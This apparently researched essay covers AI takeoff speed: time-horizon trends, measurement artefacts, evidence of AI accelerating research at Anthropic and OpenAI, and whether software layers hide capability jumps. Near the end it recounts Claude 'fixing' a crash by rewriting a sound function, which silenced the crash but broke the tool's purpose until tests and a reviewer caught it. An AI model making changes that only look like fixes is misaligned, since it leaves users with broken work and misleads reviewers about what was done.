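where $h$ is the model's time horizon and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In March 2025 the length at which models succeeded 80% of the time was about a fifth of the length at which they succeeded half the time, so $\beta$ was about 0.86. For success on a given task to rise from 10% to 90%, the horizon must then grow about 160-fold, which is a little over seven doublings. That takes more than four years if the horizon doubles every seven months, and just over two years if it doubles every 3.6 months. If success depended less on task length, $\beta$ would be smaller and the rise would take longer.

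The MIT researchers examined thousands of real-world tasks and found that AI was improving quickly, but more smoothly than in a crashing wave. They concluded that such waves are the exception. This is better evidence about the wider economy than METR's tests, which are mostly about software. Smoother improvement should make the change easier for workers to see coming, though it can still be fast. Even the waves in METR's tests take years, so they would count as steps only for people or institutions that need longer than that to respond.

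GPT-5 always passed a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third, so some tasks probably switch from failure to success quite abruptly. The average over many tasks still rises smoothly because the tasks don't all switch at once.

### How a measure can create or conceal a jump

Researchers were debating sudden jumps in ability before they began measuring time horizons. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues, most of them at Google, collected dozens of abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, at which small language models scored close to zero and models above a certain size suddenly did well. They called these abilities emergent, meaning that nobody could have predicted them from the scores of smaller models.

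The following year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo at Stanford replied that the scoring had created most of these jumps. Suppose that an answer has ten characters, that a model gets each one right with the same probability, and that its errors are independent. If only a perfect answer counts, the scores are:

| Chance of getting each character right | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
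|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column improves steadily, but someone who sees only the second would think the ability appeared suddenly. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, most of the jumps became gradual improvements.

Some jumps are still real. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number doesn't arrive, so a user may be right to care only about perfect answers. Partial credit is better for predicting that an ability will emerge, but an all-or-nothing score is often better for judging when it becomes useful.

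The scale of a chart can also make progress look like a jump. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models went through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025, so the chart probably exaggerates their progress in those years.

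It can't explain all of the recent speed, though. In METR's January figures, the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, and the whole rise is above the easy stretch. Fithian doesn't make this comparison, and it is only a rough check because it uses two models and the margins of error are wide.

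Whether progress looks like a jump can also depend on the success rate used. When Opus 4.6 seemed to leap ahead in early 2026, a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* noticed that it did so only on the chart for 50% success. On the 80% chart, it lay close to the straight line through its predecessors.

A jump can also go unnoticed if a test has too few hard questions. METR added an early version of Mythos to its chart in May 2026 but warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The old tasks couldn't have reliably distinguished a model with a true horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 100.

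High pass marks hide gradual progress. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two best on the Epoch index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. A chart of how many models passed would stay at zero even if the latest models had come much closer than those of a year earlier.

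METR asked models to design new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The ratings show a lot of progress that a count of useful designs would miss.

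### Steady progress and sudden equivalence

Even if a measure is perfect and progress is completely steady, the effect can be sudden once AI reaches the level of whatever it competes with. Chess shows this well because its Elo ratings convert directly into expected scores, with a draw counting as half a win. A player whose rating is $D$ points above the opponent's has an expected score of

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

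Take an engine that gains 50 points every year against a human whose rating stays the same:

| Year | Engine's rating compared with the human's | Engine's expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 below | 24% |
| 2 | 100 below | 36% |
| 4 | Equal | 50% |
| 6 | 100 above | 64% |
| 8 | 200 above | 76% |

At the start, the engine loses most games but wins often enough to be a useful sparring partner. By the end, it wins about three out of every four points. Someone who wants advice on the best move will ask whichever is better, which means the human in year 3 and the engine in year 5. The engine improved by the same 50 rating points in each of those years, but in the middle of the period it went from helping the human to replacing them as an adviser.

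Progress is even harder to notice when the engine starts further behind. If it had started 800 points behind, a 50-point gain in the first year would have raised its expected score from 1.0% to 1.3%. The same gain in the year after it drew level would raise its score from 50% to 57%. A human judging by the early results would think there was plenty of time left.

The blogger jzhao describes the real history similarly, saying that chess engines gained about 50 Elo points a year for forty years, and that grandmasters went from winning nine games in ten against them to losing nine in ten within a decade. These figures don't quite fit together, because the Elo formula puts the gap between an expected score of 10% and one of 90% at about 760 points. At 50 points a year that takes about 15 years, which is longer than a decade but still short compared with forty years.

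In jzhao's other example, engines that did the work of horses improved by about 20% a decade for two centuries. Horses were barely affected for the first 120 years, and then 90% of them disappeared within a generation. People wanted horses for traction, and most horses had no other work once engines provided it more cheaply. Human jobs usually combine many tasks. If AI reaches human level at those tasks in different years, a job can change gradually, unless most of its tasks lie on the plateau that Hanson described.

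## Has AI begun to speed up its own improvement?

AI has probably begun to speed up its own improvement, at least at Anthropic, but outsiders can't check by how much. The speed of AI research is the best place to look for a feedback loop because it should change months or years before products and jobs do. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* warns that automating AI research could compress many years of progress into months.

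The growth models also make different predictions about research speed. If a shortage of chips for experiments is a hard limit, AI should speed research up a little and then add no further speed. If returns to research are high enough for an explosion, the pace should keep rising even without extra chips or staff. A single fast year fits both predictions, so to tell them apart we need to know what caused it and whether the pace is still rising.

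### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence comes from an investigation METR conducted at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models and records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers and spending on AI agents. METR also interviewed about fifteen key employees. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive, and it could remove any non-public information from the published version.

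Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They reached this estimate by weighing the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index against the other evidence, and they wouldn't be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3-fold or 3-fold. They had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because new ideas get harder to find and some other input would have to grow remarkably fast to compensate.

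METR had Anthropic's own records and was confident that the company hadn't started to increase its training compute any faster than before. Faster growth in training compute was the obvious candidate to explain the past year's acceleration, and METR's finding limits how much of that acceleration the unusual size of Claude Mythos Preview can explain.

METR's best guess is that AI itself now causes most of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives METR's estimate of the share as 80%. This conclusion is much less certain than the finding about training compute. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, and much of the evidence it saw can plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic told the investigators that AI mostly assists its researchers and makes few contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw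 signs that this would soon change.

Anthropic's redactions included METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended them in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that publishing the causes of the speedup would give other companies a roadmap for going faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the research and that it was hard to say exactly how much. His reason is plausible, but the secrecy leaves the public relying on the judgement of METR, whose own staff disagreed with one another.

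METR found no bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. But it had little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in.

### Why doubling progress takes so much extra work

Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done to double progress, though a doubling may sound modest next to the multipliers in *AI 2027*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

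Cotra argues that capability depends on both training compute and algorithms, and that growth in training compute hasn't sped up. If the two normally contribute equally, algorithms must improve three times as fast as usual for capability to improve twice as fast, since the average of 3 and 1 is 2. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for some uncertainty.

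Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution is 1, so research speed rises with the square root of labour. Under these assumptions, it takes four to nine times the labour to make algorithms improve two to three times as fast.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. When research speeds up, the easy discoveries run out sooner, so Anthropic needs more and more labour to keep up the faster pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary gain is roughly tenfold, which she compares to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside.

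Anthropic's employees give a similar figure. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as without AI, double what staff had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the employees' figure comes from interviews and informal Slack polls. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and judged that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk. The sample was small, the questions were crude, and earlier METR research had shown that people are bad at estimating their own gains from AI.

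### How much came from extra chips?

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic also uses chips for experiments. Tadepalli points out that if AI lets researchers produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test those ideas. Tadepalli uses a model in which

$$\text{software progress} \propto \text{labour}^{0.55} \times \text{research compute}^{0.45}$$

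Suppose AI doubles the effective labour and Anthropic doubles the research compute to match. Progress then doubles. Without the extra compute, progress would have risen by a factor of $2^{0.55}$, or about 1.46, so the labour alone accounts for only 46% of the increase. When Tadepalli applies this reasoning to Anthropic, AI's share falls from 80% to under half.

A loop that needs the chips can't speed up as freely as one that runs on software alone, because somebody has to make and pay for the chips. This is true even if the chips count as part of the loop because AI made the extra experiments worth running.

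The dispute also affects the case for a compute bottleneck. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could only double research effort, less than the 2.5 to 3 times in the first step of Cotra's calculation. So if AI labour caused all of the acceleration, the elasticity is probably higher than 0.5, and a software-only explosion is more plausible. If extra chips caused half of it, that conclusion doesn't follow.

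In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how companies allocate their compute, how much of the research AI performs, and how well people oversee it. A few years of public data on experiment compute would probably do more to settle this argument than another staff survey.

### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI has published more than Anthropic about particular kinds of work. Its *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates how often OpenAI's agents complete research tasks unaided. The success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

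The average hides a wide spread:

| Task | Completed unaided |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

If a project needed one task of each kind, and success on one didn't affect the others, agents would complete all five without help about once in 70 attempts. This is one reason agents can save researchers a lot of time and still be far from replacing them.

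Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. The improvement since March may be overstated if researchers learned to assign jobs that agents do well, or understated if they became more ambitious and assigned harder ones.

Use of the agents has grown much faster than their success rate. OpenAI counts eight hours of continuous work as one agent workday. Each researcher used 5.7 of these a day in October, up from 0.5 in May. The median researcher's use would have cost $2,400 a day at list prices, compared with $1,500 in September.

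OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that the median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of their computing power. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive ($1/0.6$), far less than 12 times. The question was hypothetical, respondents may have hated to lose colleagues, and some may have assumed they could fall back on older agents. Still, researchers who were 12 times as productive should have been willing to give up far more.

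OpenAI's version of the Epoch index suggests much less acceleration than Anthropic's, but the two can't be compared fairly because their baselines differ. OpenAI's baseline is Epoch AI's own figure, from a period when reasoning models had already steepened the trend, while METR's baseline for Anthropic starts in March 2024 and so includes some slower months.

TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that more research activity doesn't show that science is advancing faster. In its earlier September report, *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it expected overall progress to lag behind measures of research activity. It also said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028.

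### Choosing the right experiment

If AI could choose better experiments, a company would need fewer chips to make the same discovery. *AI 2027* had to guess how good AI would be at this, but *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) has now measured how well current models do it.

TasteVal has eight open-ended AI research tasks. A model designs experiments, reads the results and decides what to try next, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, carries out the experiments. This separates a model's skill at choosing experiments from its skill at programming. Each run ends after 40 hours of use on an H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, or after 120 hours of elapsed time. Twenty-four human experts also attempted the tasks, with at least two working on each, and the best human attempt at each task became the baseline.

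Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, so it needed about 43% of the computing power to reach the same score. Its runs also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The 95% interval for the efficiency ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the model is probably ahead of these experts, but its lead may be slight. The baseline is also the best of only two or three people, so it doesn't show how the model compares with the best researcher in the field.

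The trend is harder to interpret because it depends on the measure used. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every fourteen months before that. But when Sherburn looked at the models' final scores, progress continued at its old pace, with a doubling every 14.6 months.

A model's scores can rise steadily while its efficiency relative to experts grows faster and faster, if extra computing power helps people less as they approach the top scores. Suppose an expert needs twice the computing power to gain five points near the bottom of the scale and eight times the computing power to gain five points near the top. A model that gains five points a year would double its relative efficiency in a year near the bottom and multiply it by eight in a year near the top. The efficiency trend matters more to a company short of chips. The scores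 are a better guide to whether the models themselves started improving faster, and they show no sign of that.

TasteVal also gives the model a problem to work on, and models perform worse when they have to judge which research is worth doing at all. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked models which proposal in each pair experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Human researchers agree an estimated 77% of the time.

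OpenAI's staff see a similar division. Its safety researchers and the people who refine models after their initial training credited humans with every core idea they named for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. But some who worked on the newer model's initial training said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One of them had the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Infobae also quotes a researcher who had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

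### Naam's doubts and Patel's reply

Ramez Naam, who calculated that the feedback loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, is sceptical of this evidence. He thinks that AI still works reliably only on short tasks, that further gains are getting harder to find, and that the cost keeps rising.

OpenAI's figures support Naam about task length. On METR's time-horizon curve, with its March 2025 steepness, success rates of 46% and 35% on the two groups of tasks both imply a horizon of about two and a half hours, compared with METR's figure of 27 hours for the best public models. But the same calculation suggests that OpenAI's horizon has doubled every three to four months since March, close to METR's 3.6 months, while Naam found much slower growth between June and October. Either most of the improvement came in the spring or the measure is sensitive to which success rate one uses.

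He is also partly right about costs. The median researcher's bill rose by 62% between September and October. At that rate it would reach about $780,000 a day by the following October, so the growth in use has to slow a lot. Part of the acceleration may therefore come from a one-time change, as a company goes from using few agents to using as many as it can afford. But the price of a given ability is falling quickly, and list prices are higher than what OpenAI pays to run its own models.

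Another doubt concerns the work that isn't programming. In July, Kwa, a researcher at METR, modelled what the growth in Anthropic's code output implied about its research. One reader commented that if researchers spend half their time on other work, and more code can't replace that work, faster coding can at most double what they produce. A company whose code output much more than doubles either has sped up the other work too or is writing code it doesn't need.

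The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel replied to Naam that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved abruptly. Anyone extrapolating from AI's earlier weak results on proofs would have expected the Olympiad gold medals and the Navier–Stokes solution much later.

AI research resembles mathematics in some ways. Both happen on a computer, and both often produce something a computer can check, such as a proof or a test score. AI companies can use those checks to train the next model. The big difference is that checking a proof takes little computing, while finding out whether a new training method works at full scale may take thousands of chips several weeks.

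OpenAI's success rates don't quite fit the comparison either, because code for running a model is among the work its agents do worst, even though it is fairly easy to test. Patel's example is a good reason not to expect AI's present weaknesses at research to last, but a weaker reason to expect them all to disappear at once.

### Earlier dates and steeper curves

The METR report changed many people's forecasts. Mowshowitz wrote that many forecasters now expected powerful AI sooner, and that a naive extrapolation put fully automated self-improvement less than a year away. He also quoted Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation by the end of that year. Cotra thought the findings pointed to much earlier dates than most outside researchers had projected, including the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*. That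 team also updated its forecasts in November. Even Christiano now expects very rapid progress soon.

Anthropic told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Under the company's policy, progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that models from as early as July had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, although it agreed that their catastrophic risks were low.

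These changes mostly concern dates, and an earlier takeoff doesn't necessarily mean a faster one. If a forecaster moves full automation from 2034 to 2029 but still expects AI to go from automating a fifth of cognitive tasks to all of them in the three years before it, the takeoff starts five years earlier but lasts just as long. In practice, earlier dates and faster takeoffs often go together. In Davidson's model, for example, lowering the compute needed for full automation both brings it forward and shortens the takeoff.

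To know the shape of takeoff, we need to know whether progress is still accelerating. Anthropic's results since October 2025 fit a line with one bend about as well as a curve that keeps getting steeper. METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen again, which would favour the curve, but a year is a short time to tell the two apart.

Reports of rising productivity are limited evidence that AI progress is accelerating. Suppose that returns to research are about 1, and that research effort and algorithmic efficiency would each triple every year without AI's help. For algorithms to keep improving at twice that pace, or ninefold a year, research effort must also grow ninefold a year, so AI must supply an extra threefold increase every year. If labour has only half the weight in research effort, as in Cotra's calculation, AI must make researchers nine times as productive every year,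 which means doubling their productivity about every 3.8 months. Anthropic's staff reported a doubling over a few months, but even if they were right, that might only be enough to keep progress at its new speed.

A naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which is why Cotra's title for the alarming case includes an "if". For the acceleration to compound, AI would have to speed up researchers faster than their problems get harder.

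Christiano defines takeoff speed by world output, so gradual progress inside the laboratories could still count as a fast takeoff if it came before the economy had time to respond.

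## How could layers of software absorb a gain in capability?

Suppose someone photographs a letter from the tax office and asks an app what it means. The app, which is the part the person sees, adds instructions to the photo and question, such as a request to answer in plain language. It sends everything to the company that runs the AI model through a programming interface, an agreed format for requests and answers. The model turns the request into an answer. It runs as a program on a server, where an operating system gives it memory and processor time. At the bottom layer, chips do the arithmetic, often trillions of multiplications for a single reply.

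Engineers can replace most of these parts without telling the person with the letter. In one week they might install newer chips, update the operating system and switch to a better model, and the app would still show the same text box. But its explanation of the letter might be much better, which is the main difficulty with the idea that software layers can absorb a gain in capability.

### Information hiding and the hourglass

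Computer scientists worked out how to build replaceable software parts more than fifty years ago. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) used the example of a program that indexes titles. The program repeatedly moves the first word of each title to the end until every word has been at the front, then sorts all the resulting versions alphabetically. "Against the singularity hypothesis" would appear four times, under A, H, S and T.

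Parnas put each decision that might change inside a single module, an approach he called information hiding. One module stored the text, and the others could get text only by calling it, for example to retrieve the third character of the second word in line five. Most programmers would have written one module for each step (reading the titles, shifting the words, sorting and printing), and every module would have depended on exactly how the program stored text in memory. A programmer who later wanted to pack the characters into memory differently would have to change every module in that design but only one in Parnas's.

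In Parnas's design, a "user could not detect" whether the program had sorted the whole list in advance or was finding each entry when needed. The user here is another part of the program. Engineers are free to change only what an interface leaves unspecified, and Parnas admitted that he had mistakenly specified the order of the shifted titles. Nothing depended on that order, and specifying it ruled out some better designs.

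Beck (2016) formalized a similar idea as a theorem in *On the Hourglass Model*. In an hourglass design, one narrow layer in the middle connects many applications above it to many technologies below. On the internet, that layer is the Internet Protocol. Email, games and video calls all send data in small addressed packets, which can travel by copper wire, optical fibre or radio. Applications can't bypass the middle layer, so an engineer can replace copper with fibre without rewriting the email program.

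Now compare two possible middle layers, one of which promises less than the other. Any technology that can keep the stronger promise can also keep the weaker one, and anything a programmer can build on the weaker promise also works on the stronger one. In symbols,

$$\text{technologies}(\text{weak}) \supseteq \text{technologies}(\text{strong}), \qquad \text{applications}(\text{weak}) \subseteq \text{applications}(\text{strong})$$

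A weaker layer therefore gives engineers more freedom in what they put beneath it but less to build on above it. Beck advises deciding which applications are essential and then looking for the weakest layer that supports them. The trade-off isn't always strict. *Exposed Buffer Architecture* (2022) notes that changing the layer's strength may leave one side unchanged.

Glazkov (2024) applied the hourglass to AI tools. In his project Breadboard, every "recipe" for an AI task is a file in one common format. The file's syntax can change, but he thinks its meaning has to stay roughly constant for the design to keep working.

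The interface to a chat model has almost no fixed meaning of this kind. It specifies that text goes in and text comes out, but not that the text is correct. Nobody quoted here applies Beck's theorem to chat models, but it fits them well. Almost any model can go underneath such a weak interface, but its specification alone supports very few applications. Companies have still built thousands of products on the interface by relying on what the current model happens to do.

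### Apple's change of processor

A well-known recent example of replacing a lower layer is Apple's announcement on 22 June 2020 that it would move its Mac computers from Intel's processors to its own within about two years (Apple, 2020). A processor can run only its own instruction set, a fixed list of basic operations, and Apple's processors have a different set from Intel's. Existing Mac programs would not have run on the new machines without a way to translate their instructions.

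Apple let developers publish "universal" programs containing a version for each processor, and said most developers could get these running in days. It also wrote a translator, Rosetta 2, for programs that nobody had updated. When someone opens an Intel program, the Mac's operating system passes its code to Rosetta, which translates it into instructions for Apple's processor. The system then runs the translated copy.

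The first Rosetta, from Apple's earlier move to Intel, translated programs while they ran. According to MacStories' *The Mac's Transition to Apple Silicon*, Rosetta 2 is faster because it does most of the translation when a program is installed. The Eclectic Light Company's *Rosetta 2* (2022) found that translating a small program took less than 0.0125 seconds and left almost no sign except an entry in the system's records. According to Apple's security guide, when another program queries macOS for the identity of a translated one, the system returns the identity of the Intel original.

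Apple's *About the Rosetta translation environment* describes translation as "mostly transparent" to the user, although some programs start or run more slowly. Rosetta can't translate some software, including extensions to the core of the operating system and programs that simulate an entire Intel computer. Both depend on details that ordinary programs leave to the layers below.

People noticed the new processor mostly through its effects. Consumer Reports' *MacBook Air With M1 Chip* reported that the new Air played video for 10.75 hours on a charge, compared with 7 for the previous model. The new MacBook Pro lasted 15 hours, more than twice as long as the old one. Both machines ran cooler, and the Air no longer needed a fan. Old programs took slightly longer to open the first time and then worked as usual. According to AppleInsider's *The M1 MacBook Air is nearly as transformative as the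 original*, the vast majority of users wouldn't know or care how their programs ran, but would feel the jump in speed.

Apple intended Rosetta, its translator for Intel programs, to be temporary. According to Apple's support page, Rosetta will work only for certain old games from macOS 28, the next major version. macOS 27 already warns some people who open Intel programs. TechRepublic's *Apple Begins Rosetta’s Final Phase as Intel Mac Era Winds Down* reports that this last phase coincides with the end of new macOS versions for Intel machines. Developers have had years to adapt, but anyone who depends on an abandoned program will see it stop working after an update. For that person, Rosetta will have postponed a sudden change rather than made it gradual.

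### Manufactured normalcy

The writer Venkatesh Rao thinks most technology reaches people in a similarly disguised form. In 2012, on his blog Ribbonfarm, he asked why the future never seems to arrive, although anyone who looks back twenty years can see how much has changed. His explanation was "manufactured normalcy", the process by which people fit each new technology into an experience they already know, partly by design and partly by habit.

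His main example is air travel. A jet flies at 500 miles an hour and could perform frightening acrobatics, but airlines strictly limit its climbs, turns and acceleration. Passengers feel nothing that their ancestors couldn't have felt on a boat or a fast chariot. Fighter pilots and a few passengers in emergencies learn what flight is really like. Likewise, a smartphone is a small computer that people think of as a phone, and the web seemed familiar because it looked like a collection of documents.

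Rao also claims that products succeed when they leave the user's experience nearly unchanged, even if the underlying technology has changed radically. He calls this the Milo Criterion. Designers therefore limit what a technology does to what people can easily absorb. His counterexample is Google Wave, a mixture of email and chat that was technically possible but too different from what people knew, and that Google soon abandoned.

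This claim is hard to test because people can nearly always find something familiar about a product after it succeeds. The smartphone resembles a phone, but it also changed how people find their way, meet partners and spend their evenings.

The air-travel example has a related weakness because it covers only what happens in the cabin. Rao mentions that the voyage from India to the United States once took months and the flight now takes 17 hours, but he thinks passengers can't grasp what that means. Yet even if the flight was dull, someone who works on another continent and can get home in time for a parent's funeral has felt the change.

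### The argument in steps

None of these writers makes the whole case that software layers soften a jump in AI capability. Assembled from their ideas, with the gaps filled in, it goes like this:

1. Most people reach AI models through layers of software with stable interfaces.
2. A stable interface lets engineers replace what lies beneath it without changing how people use the system.
3. Companies have a reason to keep interfaces familiar, because products that disrupt people's habits tend to fail.
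4. People judge how fast technology is changing mainly by what they experience when they use it.
5. Therefore, when AI capability jumps, the change people feel will be smaller or more gradual than the jump.

The first premise describes how companies sell AI today. Parnas and Beck support the second, though they were writing about programs rather than people. Rao supports the third and would probably accept the fourth. The argument also applies these premises to a jump in AI capability, which none of the three writers does.

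The conclusion doesn't quite follow, because the second premise is about how people use a system, while the change they feel also includes what they get out of it. The argument works only if the layers hold back part of the gain, or at least keep people from noticing it. They could do this by hiding, delaying or weakening the gain.

**Hiding** means that users don't notice the gain. A company puts a better model behind an unchanged chat box, and somebody who asks for a pancake recipe still gets a good one. In a later essay, Rao describes AI as an "uncredited and formless modifier" of other technologies. An amateur presses the usual button on a camera and gets a picture that looks professional, with no sign that AI improved it.

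**Delay** means the gain arrives late. A bank might build a customer-service tool on one version of a model and keep that version for months after a better one appears, because its staff have tested the old version and know where it fails.

**Attenuation** means that only part of the gain reaches the user. An email program might use its model only to suggest three short replies. If the company installs a model that could settle a whole dispute with a supplier, the user still sees three short replies, perhaps better worded. This loss is easiest to measure in programming, where researchers can compare the code AI writes with the software companies release.

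Apple's transition involved all three. Rosetta hid the change of processor, old programs reached full speed only when their developers updated them, and until then they lost some speed in translation.

### When does a delay make change gradual?

Delay and attenuation don't necessarily turn a step into an interval. Suppose a new release raises what a model can do for its users from 0 to 100 on an arbitrary scale, and compare what the average user gets under different arrangements:

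| | Release day | After 3 months | After 6 months | After 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets the full gain at once | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Everyone waits six months | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Everyone gets a quarter of the gain | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| A tenth of users switch each month | 0 | 30 | 60 | 100 |

Delaying the gain by six months for everyone, or passing on only a quarter of it, makes the jump later or smaller but just as sudden. The rise is gradual only if users switch at different times, and then only on average, because each user still gets the full gain at once. A smooth curve for the whole economy could therefore be made up of many abrupt changes in individual offices.

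Layers help stagger a change when different companies control them and update at different times. But they can also let a change reach everyone at once. Factory owners had to rebuild their factories to get much out of electric motors, whereas an AI company can replace the model beneath its chat box overnight. Everyone who uses the app then gets the new model without installing anything. Because the stable interface hides the change, they don't have to learn anything either, which removes one of the usual reasons for delay.

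### A better model gives different answers

The comparison with Apple fails at an important point, because Rosetta is meant to keep a program's behavior the same, while a company installs a better AI model to get different answers. If a spreadsheet had shown different totals on the new processor, Apple would have had a bug to fix. With AI, the interface can hide which model wrote an answer, but it still delivers the answer directly to the user.

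The comparison fits the lower layers of the stack better. A company that moves the same model to faster chips should get answers of the same quality, so users notice at most a shorter wait or a lower price. A takeoff would include many gains of this kind, but it would also include gains in what models can do, and users would soon notice those through any interface that shows them the results.

How soon someone notices that a model has improved depends largely on what they ask for. Suppose a person makes 100 requests a month, of which the old model handled 95 well and the new one handles 99. The failure rate has fallen by four fifths, but the person gets only four more good answers a month and may not notice the change. A scientist whose 100 requests are much harder might see the number of good answers rise from 10 to 60. Both use the same chat box, so the first person would miss the gain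 because the old model already handled most of their requests, not because of the interface.

Interfaces also differ in how much they let users ask for. With an accelerator pedal, a driver can control only how hard the car pulls, even if the car becomes capable of more. A text box accepts any request that someone can put into words. If an agent that can write and run software replaces a simple chatbot behind the box, some people will start asking it to build software, even though the screen looks the same. A chat box may therefore hide a change of model well without reducing the gain very much.

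Rao's later essay also suggests that software won't hide gains in AI completely. He says he moved from an Intel Mac to one with Apple's processor almost without noticing, except that programs under Rosetta seemed a little slow and used more battery. But he predicts that mature AI "will never be an invisible presence", because people will feel more capable when it works and annoyed when it fails. He thinks chatbots are a passing phase, after which AI will mostly work inside familiar tools. His prediction is partly a matter of taste, but it's notable because he also came up with the idea of manufactured normalcy.

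The fourth premise is also doubtful because people feel the effects of AI they never use. A translator who has never opened a chatbot can lose half her clients to one. For those clients, ordering a translation may feel much the same as before, only cheaper, but the layers of software that make the change comfortable for them don't soften her loss of work.

### Is AI the next programming language?

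Programmers have a version of the abstraction argument in which AI is itself the new layer. Early programmers plugged in wires or entered binary numbers. Assembly language then gave each processor instruction a short name. Languages such as C and Java let people write something closer to algebra and English, which a program called a compiler turned into processor instructions. The engineer Siddhartha Rai argues in BLOG@CACM's *How AI Raises the Bar for Developers* that AI models "merely raise the level" at which programmers work. A model can write a sorting program, but somebody still has to tell it what the records are, which part of each record to sort by, where the data is and what the result should look like.

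Haldar's *Metaphors for thinking about LLMs* discusses the hypothesis that large language models could be a fourth generation of programming language, after punch cards, assembly and high-level languages. O'Reilly's *Can Language Models Replace Compilers?* points out that COBOL, which appeared in 1959, was already an attempt to make programming as easy as writing English. If the hypothesis is right, AI coding is the latest in a series of changes, and the profession absorbed the earlier ones, which would favour an interval over a step.

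The main objection is that a compiler makes guarantees about its output and a language model doesn't. In Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), an engineer at the security company asked three leading models of the time to translate a tiny C program that adds 1 to a number into Python. All three gave the obvious translation, which is subtly wrong. A C integer has a maximum value, commonly 2,147,483,647. C doesn't define what happens when a program adds 1 to that maximum, so the result might wrap round to a negative number or the program might crash. Python gives 2,147,483,648.

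Those models are now a year old, but ability is only part of the difficulty. Nobody can translate the program exactly without knowing what its author expected to happen when the number reaches its limit. The number may never get that high, or another part of the program may rely on it wrapping round. A more capable model could notice the ambiguity and ask, whereas a compiler doesn't need that information.

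The same engineer describes a less artificial failure. A Trail of Bits tool that detects copied code crashed while a developer was using it. Claude blamed a complicated function and rewrote it, which stopped the crash, but the tool no longer found anything. The original function had been fine; the developer had two files whose names differed only in capitalization, which Macs treat as the same name by default. Only the tests and a human reviewer who knew the tool revealed the mistake.

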